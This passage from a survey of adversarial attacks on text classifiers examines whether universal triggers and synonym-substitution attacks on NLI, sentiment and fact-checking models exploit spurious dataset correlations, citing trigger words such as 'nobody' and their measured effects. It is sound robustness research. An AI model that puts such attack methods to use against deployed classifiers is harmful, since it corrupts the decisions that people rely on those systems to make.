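A reader may well take "Nobody there are animals outdoors" as a denial, so the model's switch to "contradiction" could be reasonable. "Championship" raises a similar doubt because it adds a detail that the premise doesn't support, which makes "neutral" the correct label. "Tv" raises less doubt because it negates nothing and adds almost no meaning, yet it did more damage than "no".

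Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured how much the change of meaning matters in fact checking. Their model, a version of RoBERTa, read a claim with some evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. When they used the same kind of search to find triggers that would turn "supports" into "refutes", the model's F1 score on supported claims fell from 0.938 to 0.060. But eight of the 18 best triggers across all the label changes were negations such as "nobody" and "nowhere", which can change a claim's meaning.

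They then added a second goal to the search, which was to keep the claim's meaning similar with and without the trigger, as rated by a separate model. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation, and F1 on supported claims fell only to 0.702. The new triggers did no damage on average when the target was to change the label from "not enough information" to "supports". The second goal also leaves the search fewer words to choose from, so some of the damage that disappeared may have come from a genuine fault in the model. Still, most of the original drop in F1 seems to have depended on words that change the claim's meaning.

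Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had already tried a negation that can't affect the answer. They added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in a MultiNLI evaluation set, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 70.5% to 47.2%. This drop is weak evidence that the models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, because they didn't mistake more pairs for contradictions but called more of them neutral. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, also lowered the average, to 53.3%.

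Naik and colleagues think the extra words caused errors by making the hypothesis less similar to the premise. Length may also have contributed, since longer hypotheses are more often neutral in SNLI and, to a lesser degree, in MultiNLI. Either way, the models were relying on a surface pattern other than the word "not". Repeating the test with "tv" in a harmless clause would be informative, because "tv" has no role in negation that could complicate the result.

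### Where word counts fall short

Wallace and colleagues also compared their SQuAD triggers, the strings built around a false answer, with word counts. SQuAD has no fixed labels, so they adapted PMI by counting, for each type of question, the words within four positions of the correct answer.

The search produced a trigger that seemed to fit the explanation only in part. It contained "because", the word most strongly associated with the position before an answer to a "why" question. But it also contained "how", which never appears in that position, and "known", whose association with it ranked at the 1st percentile. The table shows how often the model returned exactly the false answer.

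| Question type | False answer alone | Best of 20 strings built from high-PMI words | Trigger found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

High-PMI words helped noticeably only for "who". Word order also mattered, which a count of single words can't explain. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words in the "why" trigger, its success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7% on average. Shuffling a "who" trigger lowered its success rate only from 34.4% to 27.8%.

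Part of each trigger also suited only the model it came from. Removing some words and punctuation from the "why" trigger raised its success rate on a model with different word vectors from 49.7% to 72.9%. The removed parts had made the attack less effective on that model, so they can't have reflected a weakness that both models learned from SQuAD.

The contract-clause study by Xu and colleagues found a result between those for SNLI and SQuAD. Nine out of ten clauses in their dataset, drawn from online terms of service, are fair. Plain PMI tends to pick very rare words in such data, so they also used local mutual information, which weights PMI by how often the word and the label occur together. Eight words chosen by local mutual information, all typical of fair clauses, produced the 20-point drop in accuracy on unfair clauses, while eight chosen by plain PMI lowered it only from 80% to about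 76%.

The second figure serves as a control. It suggests that inserting eight words does little harm in itself, and that the words must be common as well as lopsided for the attack to work. The gradient-guided search cut accuracy to 16.9% with an eight-token string, a drop of about 63 points, compared with about 20 for counting. In a test, 19 people found the counted words harder to spot than search results that included word fragments, but easier to spot than search results without them.

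### Finding triggers without any data

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) searched for triggers using a trained model and none of its data. They started with the string "the the the" and kept changing its words to make the model as confident as possible in one label. The resulting strings, which they called "class impressions", were mostly gibberish for SNLI, but they could replace real examples in the trigger search.

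The search found "nobody" again, which cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06% for ESIM and 0.18% for DA, although the search used only ESIM. With hypotheses alone, it also found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which cut both models' accuracy to below 1%. An animal's name at the front of a sentence is more like "tv" than "nobody", so these are good candidates for spurious words. The result also fills a gap in the argument, because counting words shows only that a correlation exists in the training data. The search doesn't use that data, so it can find a word only if the model responds to it.

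Singla and colleagues go further and conclude that models represent their labels by dataset artifacts. Their PMI figures support a weaker claim. The sample words they list for SNLI rank above the 98th percentile, but the averages over all the class-impression words are between the 68th and 71st percentiles, compared with about the 50th for words picked at random. Not all triggers transfer between models, either. "Orangutan" reduced ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 12%, but DA still got 75% right.

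Sentiment classifiers also have triggers, but the link to the training data is mostly a guess. Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words and still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Singla and colleagues used a similar filter, but it let through "useless endurance useless", which cut accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%. People also have reason to expect a negative verdict from a review that opens with "useless".

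Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found that the single word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment classifier's prediction on 90% of test reviews, though nobody had tampered with its training. They attribute such weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the dataset, but their evidence comes from image classifiers, where triggers built on three models usually worked on others trained on the same images. Counting how often "tomatoes" appears in the positive and negative training reviews would be the obvious way to check whether the dataset also explains the sentiment classifier's weakness.

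### From inserting words to replacing them

On SNLI, three of the four predictions have fairly good support. The successful attack words tend to occur with the target label in the training data, words chosen by counting work as attacks, and the triggers transfer to a model that wasn't used in the search. Transfer is weaker evidence for "nobody", because adding that word may change the correct answer. The contract study partly supports the second prediction, and the SQuAD results give little support to the first two. None of these teams removed the correlations from a text dataset to test whether this weakened the attacks, so the fourth prediction remains open.

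All of these attacks insert words, which is much less constrained than substituting synonyms. A trigger search can pick the word most strongly associated with the wrong label from the whole vocabulary and put it in front of any text. TextFooler has to choose among near neighbours of a word already in the text, and those may be only slightly associated with the wrong label, or not at all. It couldn't put "tv" in a sentence about dogs in a field, for example, because "tv" isn't a synonym for any word there. A model could therefore be vulnerable to the insertion of "tv" and still fail under synonym substitution for some other reason.

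Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, came closer to replacement, although they didn't search for the most damaging change. They took SNLI training pairs with one antonym in each sentence, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words, so the sentences still contradicted each other. ESIM classified 93.3% of the swapped pairs correctly, but only 68.1% of those in which the two words usually went with a different label in training. Before the swap, the corresponding figures were 97.0% and 90.0%.

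This looks like a spurious association causing errors even though the replacement preserves the right answer. However, ESIM did even worse, at 60.0%, when the two words had never appeared in that order in training. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues treat such a pair as having no usual label, so the two groups may overlap. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain some of the errors.

The association made no such difference when they swapped a general word with a specific one, such as "bridge" and "footbridge". ESIM was right on 64.8% of those pairs overall and on 71.9% of the ones whose usual label was misleading. It had the most trouble with swaps that changed the right answer. It got only 31.5% of these right, often because it kept its earlier answer.

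## An account borrowed from image recognition, 2019 to 2022

Researchers who study word-level attacks often borrow their explanation from work on images. For example, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) attributes attacks on language models to predictive features that an attacker can easily manipulate. It cites research on image classifiers for this idea and builds a defence on it.

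The best-known source, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), argued that classifiers make errors on slightly altered photographs because they use real patterns in the data that people can't see. Many researchers had treated these errors as flaws in the model, caused for instance by overfitting.

### Useful and non-robust features

In the simplest case there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any rule that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues define three kinds:

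- A *useful* feature correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. E stands for the average over everything the data source could produce.
- A *robustly useful* feature still correlates with the label after the most harmful allowed change, so that E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. Here δ is the change, and inf picks the allowed change that makes the value lowest.
- A *useful, non-robust* feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0. An attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

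The same definitions apply to words. Suppose every film review contains either "definitely" or "certainly", and "definitely" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Let f be +1 for "definitely" and −1 for "certainly". Then y · f(x) is +1 for 60% of reviews and −1 for the rest. Its average is 0.2, so the feature is useful. An attacker who is allowed to swap the two words can make y · f(x) equal −1 for every review, so the feature is also non-robust.

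The average covers the whole source, not only the training sample. If the 60–40 split were a fluke of the training set, the average over new reviews would be zero and the feature wouldn't count as useful. This account therefore doesn't cover the chance correlations that Kuleshov and colleagues described.

### Two experiments on images

The first experiment tested whether removing non-robust features from the training images makes a model harder to attack. Nobody can delete these features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a resistant model to filter them out. They had made this model by adversarial training, which means attacking a model throughout its training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images.

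For each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the resistant model's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for it as for the original. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Features that the resistant model ignored should have stayed as they were in the unrelated image, where they had no connection with that label. They trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the resistant one.

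The table shows accuracy on unmodified test images and under attacks of two strengths, where ε is the greatest allowed size of the change.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the resistant model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

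Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. This is the kind of test the fourth prediction requires, although the filter removes whatever the resistant model doesn't use, without identifying any particular signal.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary model gave that label, and saved the altered image with the new label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They picked the new labels at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so every dog was labelled "frog".

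A classifier trained on the random version got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, and one trained on the shifted version got 43.7%. Guessing would get 10%. The second result is more surprising, because everything a person can see in those training images points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned to call visible dogs "frogs" would get the test dogs wrong. The faint patterns the attack added must have helped the classifier, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the right class.

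Ilyas and colleagues also used the shifted dataset to support an explanation of transfer, in which attacks built for one model fool another. Models that pick up the same non-robust features would share the same weakness. The team trained five network designs on the dataset, and the original model's attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from it.

### Features, bugs or both

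The online journal *Distill* published several criticisms with replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained traces of robust features. An attack towards "frog" may make a picture look slightly more like a frog, and when the labels are otherwise random, even a faint trace helps a classifier. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random version but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted one. Robust features therefore partly explain the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this concern was one of their reasons for making the shifted version.

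Eric Wallace, who also led the work on universal triggers, suggested that the new classifier might just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the new one can't be copying parameters. It may well be copying features, but those wouldn't help it classify new photographs unless they really predicted the label.

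Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use such features. He altered images so that they fooled one model while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. These images fooled the target model 99.3% of the time and a newly trained model 1.7% of the time, while ordinary attacks fooled the newly trained model 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment, a classifier trained on his images scored 2.8% on the ordinary test set, compared with 33.2% for one trained on images from ordinary attacks.

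Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network memorised the wrong labels, which made it so fragile that a tiny change to the pixels flipped almost every answer. A simple rule would have withstood changes 90 times larger. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to suggest that features were the only cause.

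In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later estimated how common each kind of attack is. They trained four more copies of a model and checked whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' outputs. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels, about 40% of the successful attacks left the copies almost unaffected. When the limit was 8 levels, only 0.2% did. Attacks often exploit a quirk of one model when the changes are small, but mostly exploit features that all the copies learned when the changes are larger.

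The first experiment has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it with the 8-level attack, the classifier trained on filtered images got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. They found that non-robust features had survived the filtering or re-emerged in training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained models on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using both ordinary training and methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the least favourable method, models trained on non-robust features reached only 31% of the accuracy of models trained on the original images, while those trained on robust features reached 79%. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are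 shortcuts tied to one way of training. That could matter for text, since BERT learns to fill in hidden words before it is trained on labels.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

The features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments predict the labels of new images from the same source, so the correlation isn't a coincidence, though researchers sometimes cite the work as showing that spurious correlations make models vulnerable. The clues in SNLI also predict the labels of new examples from the same source. The two kinds of feature are objectionable for different reasons. "Sleeping" is linked with contradiction because of the crowd workers' habits, whereas a non-robust image feature could belong to the animal itself, such as a texture in its fur too fine for people to notice.

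Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that few machine-learning papers define "spurious" in causal terms. Researchers usually ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds on unseen data, is one a person would use, or causes harm. Non-robust image features are spurious in the sense that a person would not use them, although they do hold on unseen data, at least when it comes from the same source. Dataset artifacts are spurious in the sense that they are irrelevant to the task.

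For word-level attacks, whether a feature belongs to the task and whether an attacker can reverse it are separate questions:

| Feature of the text | Part of the task? | Can synonym substitution reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect" in a film review | Yes | Yes, for example with "spotless" |
| "Definitely" rather than "certainly" | No | Yes |
| Length of an SNLI hypothesis | No | No, if each word is replaced by one word |

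Only the second row fits the spurious-signal explanation. A model that relies on "perfect" can fail under attack even though the word is relevant to the task. A model that relies on length can be using an irrelevant feature, but one that this attack doesn't exploit. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the idea that models rely on features an attacker can reverse, but they don't show that those features are irrelevant to the task.

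### Spurious signals that protect a model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), showed that relying on spurious signals can even make a model harder to attack. They began with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. The core features determine the number, and the spurious ones only correlate with the core ones. If θ is the list of the model's weights and σ² is its ordinary squared error, its average error under attack is

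c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where c₁ = √(2/π), c₂ = 1 − c₁² and ε is the attacker's budget. The attack adds a cost that grows with the size of the weights, ‖θ‖_q, and the rule for measuring that size depends on which changes the attacker can make.

Take a core feature with weight 1 and a spurious feature that nearly always has the same value. Giving each a weight of ½ leaves the predictions almost unchanged, but it can lower the cost:

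- If the budget limits the total change across all features, the largest weight sets the cost, which falls from 1 to 0.5.
- If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, the cost falls from 1 to about 0.71.
- If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the cost is the sum of the weights, which stays at 1.

In the last case, the spurious feature helps the model only if it has a larger scale than the core feature. If its values are always three times those of the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the penalty falls to 0.33. A change of size ε is small relative to the values of such a feature, so adversarial training favours it.

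Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. When images broke this pattern, all ten models trained against Euclidean attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary models did, as did six of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On a second dataset with swapped backgrounds, the counts were nine and five. The effect is strong for Euclidean attacks and mixed for the others, roughly as the theory predicts.

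Moayeri and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the model was under attack. The gap in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as without one. These results depended on the test images having the same tints as the training images. They call the example contrived, and note that their spurious features may differ from those that earlier work blamed for attacks. The two papers are compatible, because a background is hard to change with a small alteration, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features as ones that a small alteration can reverse.

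Adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that training a linear classifier on attacked examples could reduce this reliance in simulated data. When the change to each feature was limited, reliance fell if the spurious correlation was moderate, or if it was very strong and the core feature was easier to learn.

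### What carries over to text

Jia and colleagues compare word substitution to an attack that limits the change to each feature, because the attacker can change every word a little. By that analogy, adversarial training should make a text model rely more on spurious signals only if they are harder to change than the words that matter. But many attacks also limit how many words they replace, and Yang and colleagues define robustness to these separately. A model that relies on many words, including irrelevant ones, might be harder to fool with such attacks. Both inferences are loose, because the theorem is about linear regression on numbers.

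A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model avoids spurious signals, since the model may rely on ones that the attack can't change, such as the length of a hypothesis.

Unlike the invisible changes made to images, a replaced word is visible, and it may also change the meaning of the text. If the list of allowed replacements includes a word that changes the right answer, the definition will count a feature as non-robust even though the model was right to respond to the change.

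Nobody appears to have published the relabelling experiment on text, and the closest recent work is on images. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Waterbirds with random labels, which broke the link between the original backgrounds and the labels. Classifiers trained on images from two standard attacks still scored 86% on ordinary test images. On the type of image they handled worst, they scored 57% and 62%, compared with 65% for a classifier trained on the original data. The attacks had apparently added background cues to the images, which suggests that non-robust features and spurious signals can overlap.

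A text version could train a new classifier only on film reviews that TextFooler had altered, each labelled with the wrong answer the attack produced, and then test it on ordinary reviews. If the classifier did better than guessing, the inserted words would have to carry clues that hold in new reviews. Rare words such as "quietus" couldn't help much, because new reviews hardly ever contain them, and chance correlations wouldn't help either. Failure would be harder to interpret, because training would also link the unaltered words in each review to the wrong label. Goh's objection would also apply. The classifier would learn something legitimate from a replacement that really changed a review's sentiment, so people would have to check the altered reviews first.

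## Two statistical models of spurious words, 2021

Counting words shows which ones correlate with a label in a particular dataset, but not why they do or how many such words to expect. In 2021 two teams used probability theory to answer both questions. Kuleshov and colleagues assumed that the correlations arise by chance, because a dataset is small compared with the vocabulary. *Competency Problems*, by Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, traced them to the habits of the people who write or collect the texts. The difference matters for attacks because enlarging a dataset evens out chance correlations but not those caused by people's habits.

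### Spurious by chance

Kuleshov and colleagues imagine a dataset with two labels, 0 and 1, in which every text is a random draw of words. Some words are informative, meaning that they really are more common under one label. Most are uninformative and have the same probability under both. In a finite dataset, though, even an uninformative word rarely splits evenly. If p̂₁ and p̂₀ are its observed frequencies in the two classes, its log-ratio is

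δ = log(p̂₁ / p̂₀).

A word counts as spurious when δ is above a threshold γ. Label 1 is the wrong answer the attacker wants, so only words that are more frequent in class 1 matter. With γ = 0.5, a spurious word is at least 1.65 times as frequent in class 1 as in class 0.

Suppose an uninformative word occurs ten times. Each occurrence is like a fair coin toss, and a split of seven to three is enough to pass the threshold. Ten tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so a vocabulary with thousands of such words will contain hundreds of spurious ones.

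The general formula replaces the coin with a normal distribution. If a class contains N words in total and a given word has probability p, the log of its observed frequency is roughly normal with variance (1/N)(1/p − 1). Since δ is the difference between two such logs, its average is zero and the two variances add up. Kuleshov and colleagues use a simple lower limit for the sum,

σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1),

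where D is the number of words in the whole dataset and p is now the highest probability of any uninformative word. With V uninformative words, the expected number of spurious ones is at least

V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If 20,000 uninformative words each have a probability of 0.00001 in a dataset of a million words, σ is about 0.32, and γ = 0.5 lies 1.58 standard deviations above the average. About 5.7% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, which gives 1,140 spurious words. The true number should be higher. If each class has half a million words, the two variances add up to 4σ², and the expected number is about 4,300.

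With 100 million words of text, each uninformative word would occur about 1,000 times and would need a split of roughly 620 to 380 to count as spurious. σ falls to 0.03, and practically no spurious words remain. But this calculation keeps the vocabulary fixed, while a larger collection also brings in new names, slang and misspellings, which occur only a few times each and can again split very unevenly. Chance correlations in a large dataset should therefore mostly involve rare words.

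### Turning spurious words into attacks

Kuleshov and colleagues then ask how many changes an attacker needs. Suppose a review has 100 words, and ten of them are informative, each twice as common under the right label as under the wrong one. Each of the ten adds log 2, or 0.69, to the evidence for the right label, for a total of 6.9.

An attacker who can insert words will choose the most lopsided ones in the vocabulary. With probability 1 − ρ, the log-ratio of the most lopsided word is above

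σ · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V)).

For the million-word dataset and ρ = 0.05, this comes to 1.14, so the word is about three times as common in the wrong class. Seven insertions of this strength outweigh the evidence of 6.9, if the next few words are about as lopsided as the first, as the proof assumes. The number of insertions needed grows with the square root of the dataset's size, so with 100 million words the attacker would need 61.

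Swapping synonyms is harder, because the attacker must choose from a short list for each word. A swap removes one word's log-ratio and adds another's, so its effect is the difference between two chance quantities, with a variance of at least 2σ². An attacker who makes T swaps needs each of them to supply 1/T of the total. If each word has S synonyms, the probability that none of them is good enough is at most

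φ = Φ( E / (√2 · T · σ) )^S,

where E is the total evidence, here 6.9. (This is the version derived in the appendix. The main text misprints the denominator.) The attack works if at least T of the review's uninformative words have a good enough synonym. With five synonyms per word, the formula guarantees that ten swaps succeed more than 99.9% of the time. For five swaps it guarantees less than one success in 10,000, although the real chance is better because the formula uses the low value of σ.

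All of this describes the data, but an attack also requires the classifier's score to follow the word counts. In naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, the score always does, because δ is exactly the amount by which a word shifts it. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that adding a spurious word, or replacing another word with one, raises the score of the wrong label by at least γ. They write that their experiments demonstrate this for most spurious words, but no experiment they report tests it directly.

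Work on images provides some support. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to between one and 5,000 images of a single class, in a training set of 60,000, and concluded that networks learn rare correlations. But a word that is correlated with one label by chance usually appears with both labels, unlike the added pattern, which appeared with only one.

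### Attacks on reviews, spam and genes

The attack that Kuleshov and colleagues tested tries every allowed replacement, keeps the one that most raises the wrong label's score, and repeats. It stops when that score reaches 90% or half the words have changed. Each replacement must be one of the word's 20 nearest synonyms and have the same part of speech. On average the attack changed about 10% of the words.

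The table shows accuracy before and under attack. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word.

| Dataset | Training texts | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 560,000 | 88.0% → 44.5% | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% |
| Spam emails | 67,900 | 97.1% → 15.1% | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% |
| Fake news | 5,300 | 90.7% → 51.0% | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% |

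The Yelp classifiers had about a hundred times as many training texts as the news classifiers, but they were not the hardest to attack. If chance were the main cause, the extra texts should have made them the hardest. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ in other ways and news articles may be much longer than reviews.

Chance doesn't seem to explain the replaced words either. In one restaurant review, one change was from "definitely" to "certainly". Both words are common, so chance is unlikely to skew their frequencies across half a million reviews. Kuleshov and colleagues write that some synonyms really do differ in frequency between classes, because a word has several meanings ("awfully great" and "awfully bad") or because of patterns that nobody understands. Their formulas, however, cover only differences due to chance. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification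 Problems* (2018), an early version of the work, already distinguished between real and chance differences.

The theory is also about swapping uninformative words, but the attack swapped informative ones too. One review described a meal as the "second worst" Thai food the writer had eaten. The attack changed "worst", a highly informative word, to "largest" and replaced several other words. Naive Bayes's confidence that the review was negative fell from 99% to 0%.

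The gene experiment is the hardest to explain by chance. The models had to distinguish real protein-coding mouse DNA from copies with half the letters changed at random. DNA encodes each building block of a protein with a group of three letters, and several groups often encode the same one. Those groups are exact synonyms because the attacker can swap them without altering the protein. Such swaps cut the LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and that of naive Bayes from 88.5% to 8.7%.

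Yet naive Bayes used only 256 features here, the counts of every possible four-letter string, and trained on 100,000 sequences. With so few features and so much data, chance should produce almost no imbalance. More likely, real genes use some groups more often than their synonyms, and the classifiers learned these differences. The correlations would then be real, though irrelevant to which protein the gene encodes.

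Transfer gives the best clue to whether neural networks rely on word counts. The next table shows each classifier's drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original Yelp reviews to the altered ones.

| Reviews altered to fool | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Convolutional network (words) | Convolutional network (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 43.5 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| LSTM | 6.9 | 61.5 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
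| Convolutional network (words) | 9.8 | 12.3 | 59.7 | 4.9 |
| Convolutional network (letters) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 45.1 |

Naive Bayes uses only word counts. The reviews that fooled it lowered the scores of the LSTM and the word-based convolutional network by about 14 points, more than reviews built against any other classifier did. Random replacements barely lowered their scores. The two networks therefore seem to rely on some of the same correlations as naive Bayes, though these may include legitimate ones, such as the correlation between "worst" and negative reviews. The score of the network that takes letters instead of words as input fell only half as much.

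Still, an attack aimed at the LSTM itself lowered its accuracy by 61.5 points. Kuleshov and colleagues think that neural networks have a further weakness in the layers that process the word vectors, of the kind known from images. As evidence, they cite an LSTM for genes that they trained on slightly shifted vectors. Its accuracy under attack was 33.9%, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary one.

### Spurious by habit

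Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should provide information about the label. With two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. They call such a task a competency problem. Even "amazing" shouldn't count as evidence for a positive review, because a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically. It appears mostly in positive reviews because of how people tend to write reviews.

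Gardner and colleagues then describe how real datasets depart from the ideal. In their model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source. When an example contains a certain word and has label 0, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. The outcome resembles that of many human habits, although nobody builds a dataset this way and they don't offer the model as psychology. For example, a crowd worker who uses "nobody" mainly to write contradictions produces few examples that have the word and a different label.

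Suppose the source supplies 1,000 examples with the word under each label, and r = 0.2. The person keeps all 1,000 with label 1 but only 800 with label 0. Label 1 now accounts for 1,000 of 1,800, or 55.6%. In general,

p(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r),

which rises from 0.5 when there is no bias to 1 when the person rejects every example with label 0.

The word "nobody" is an extreme case in SNLI. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 training pairs containing it that are labeled as contradictions and 13 that have another label. Applying the same reasoning to three labels gives an r of about 0.997.

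To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues compare a label's observed share p̂ of a word's occurrences with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p₀ is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI. A larger z is stronger evidence of bias. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, so testing each word at the usual 1% level would flag about 280 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 4.96. In a dataset with two labels, a word with r = 0.2 reaches that threshold after about 2,000 occurrences.

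The test finds words that PMI misses because z also depends on how often a word occurs. When the labels are balanced, PMI ranks words only by how unevenly they are distributed across labels. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". These words are very common but only slightly more frequent under those labels. *ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of how well language models track mental states, applied the test with a much looser threshold of 1.96 and found fewer correlated words in its benchmark than in three others.

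### Do trained models use these words?

Gardner and colleagues checked this by giving single words to a version of ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label they chose 50 words with high z and 50 with low z, each occurring at least 20 times. They entered each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the model gave the label.

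The high-z words raised that probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, compared with the low-z words. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the same test with RoBERTa gave a difference of 2.2 points for entailment.

As Gardner and colleagues concede, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. A shift of 15 points when the word is the only input could also be far too small to change the model's answer to a full pair of sentences.

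Serrano and colleagues tested whole sentences instead. They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and split the test examples containing them by whether the example had the word's usual label or a different one. A model that ignored the association should be equally accurate on both groups. RoBERTa was more accurate on examples with the usual label in SNLI and in a dataset of duplicate questions, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below one in 10¹⁶. On a third dataset, QNLI, the evidence was borderline.

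This is better evidence that the words matter in normal use, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite". SNLI premises describe photographs, which hardly ever reveal anyone's favourite thing, so hypotheses with this word are nearly always neutral. The few exceptions may be poor examples that any model would find hard.

### What more data would change

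The table compares an unbiased word with one that has r = 0.2. For each word, it shows the range in which label 1's share of the occurrences should fall about 95% of the time.

| Occurrences of the word | No bias | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | 25–86% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 52–59% |
| 100,000 | 49.7–50.3% | 55.2–55.9% |

With ten occurrences, the two words are practically indistinguishable. As the dataset grows, the unbiased word settles at 50% and the biased one at 55.6%. More data from the same source therefore removes chance correlations but leaves those caused by bias, which become easier to detect. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the threshold. More annotators would help only to the extent that their habits differ, because shared instructions and ordinary usage bias them all in the same direction.

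The results for RTE are weak evidence against chance as the explanation. A dataset a hundred times smaller should contain more chance correlations, yet the model trained on it responded less to them. But the comparison used a different model for each dataset, and a small dataset also gives a model less opportunity to learn any correlation.

A bias that is easy to detect may be of little use to an attacker. In naive Bayes, a rejection rate of r gives a word a log-ratio of −log(1 − r). For r = 0.2 this is 0.22, so it would take 32 such words to outweigh the evidence of 6.9 in the example review. "Nobody", with r near 0.997, would contribute almost 6 on its own. This fits the success of one-word triggers on SNLI, but it doesn't help explain synonym substitution, which can rarely introduce a word so strongly biased. TextFooler also never replaces function words such as "for" and "to".

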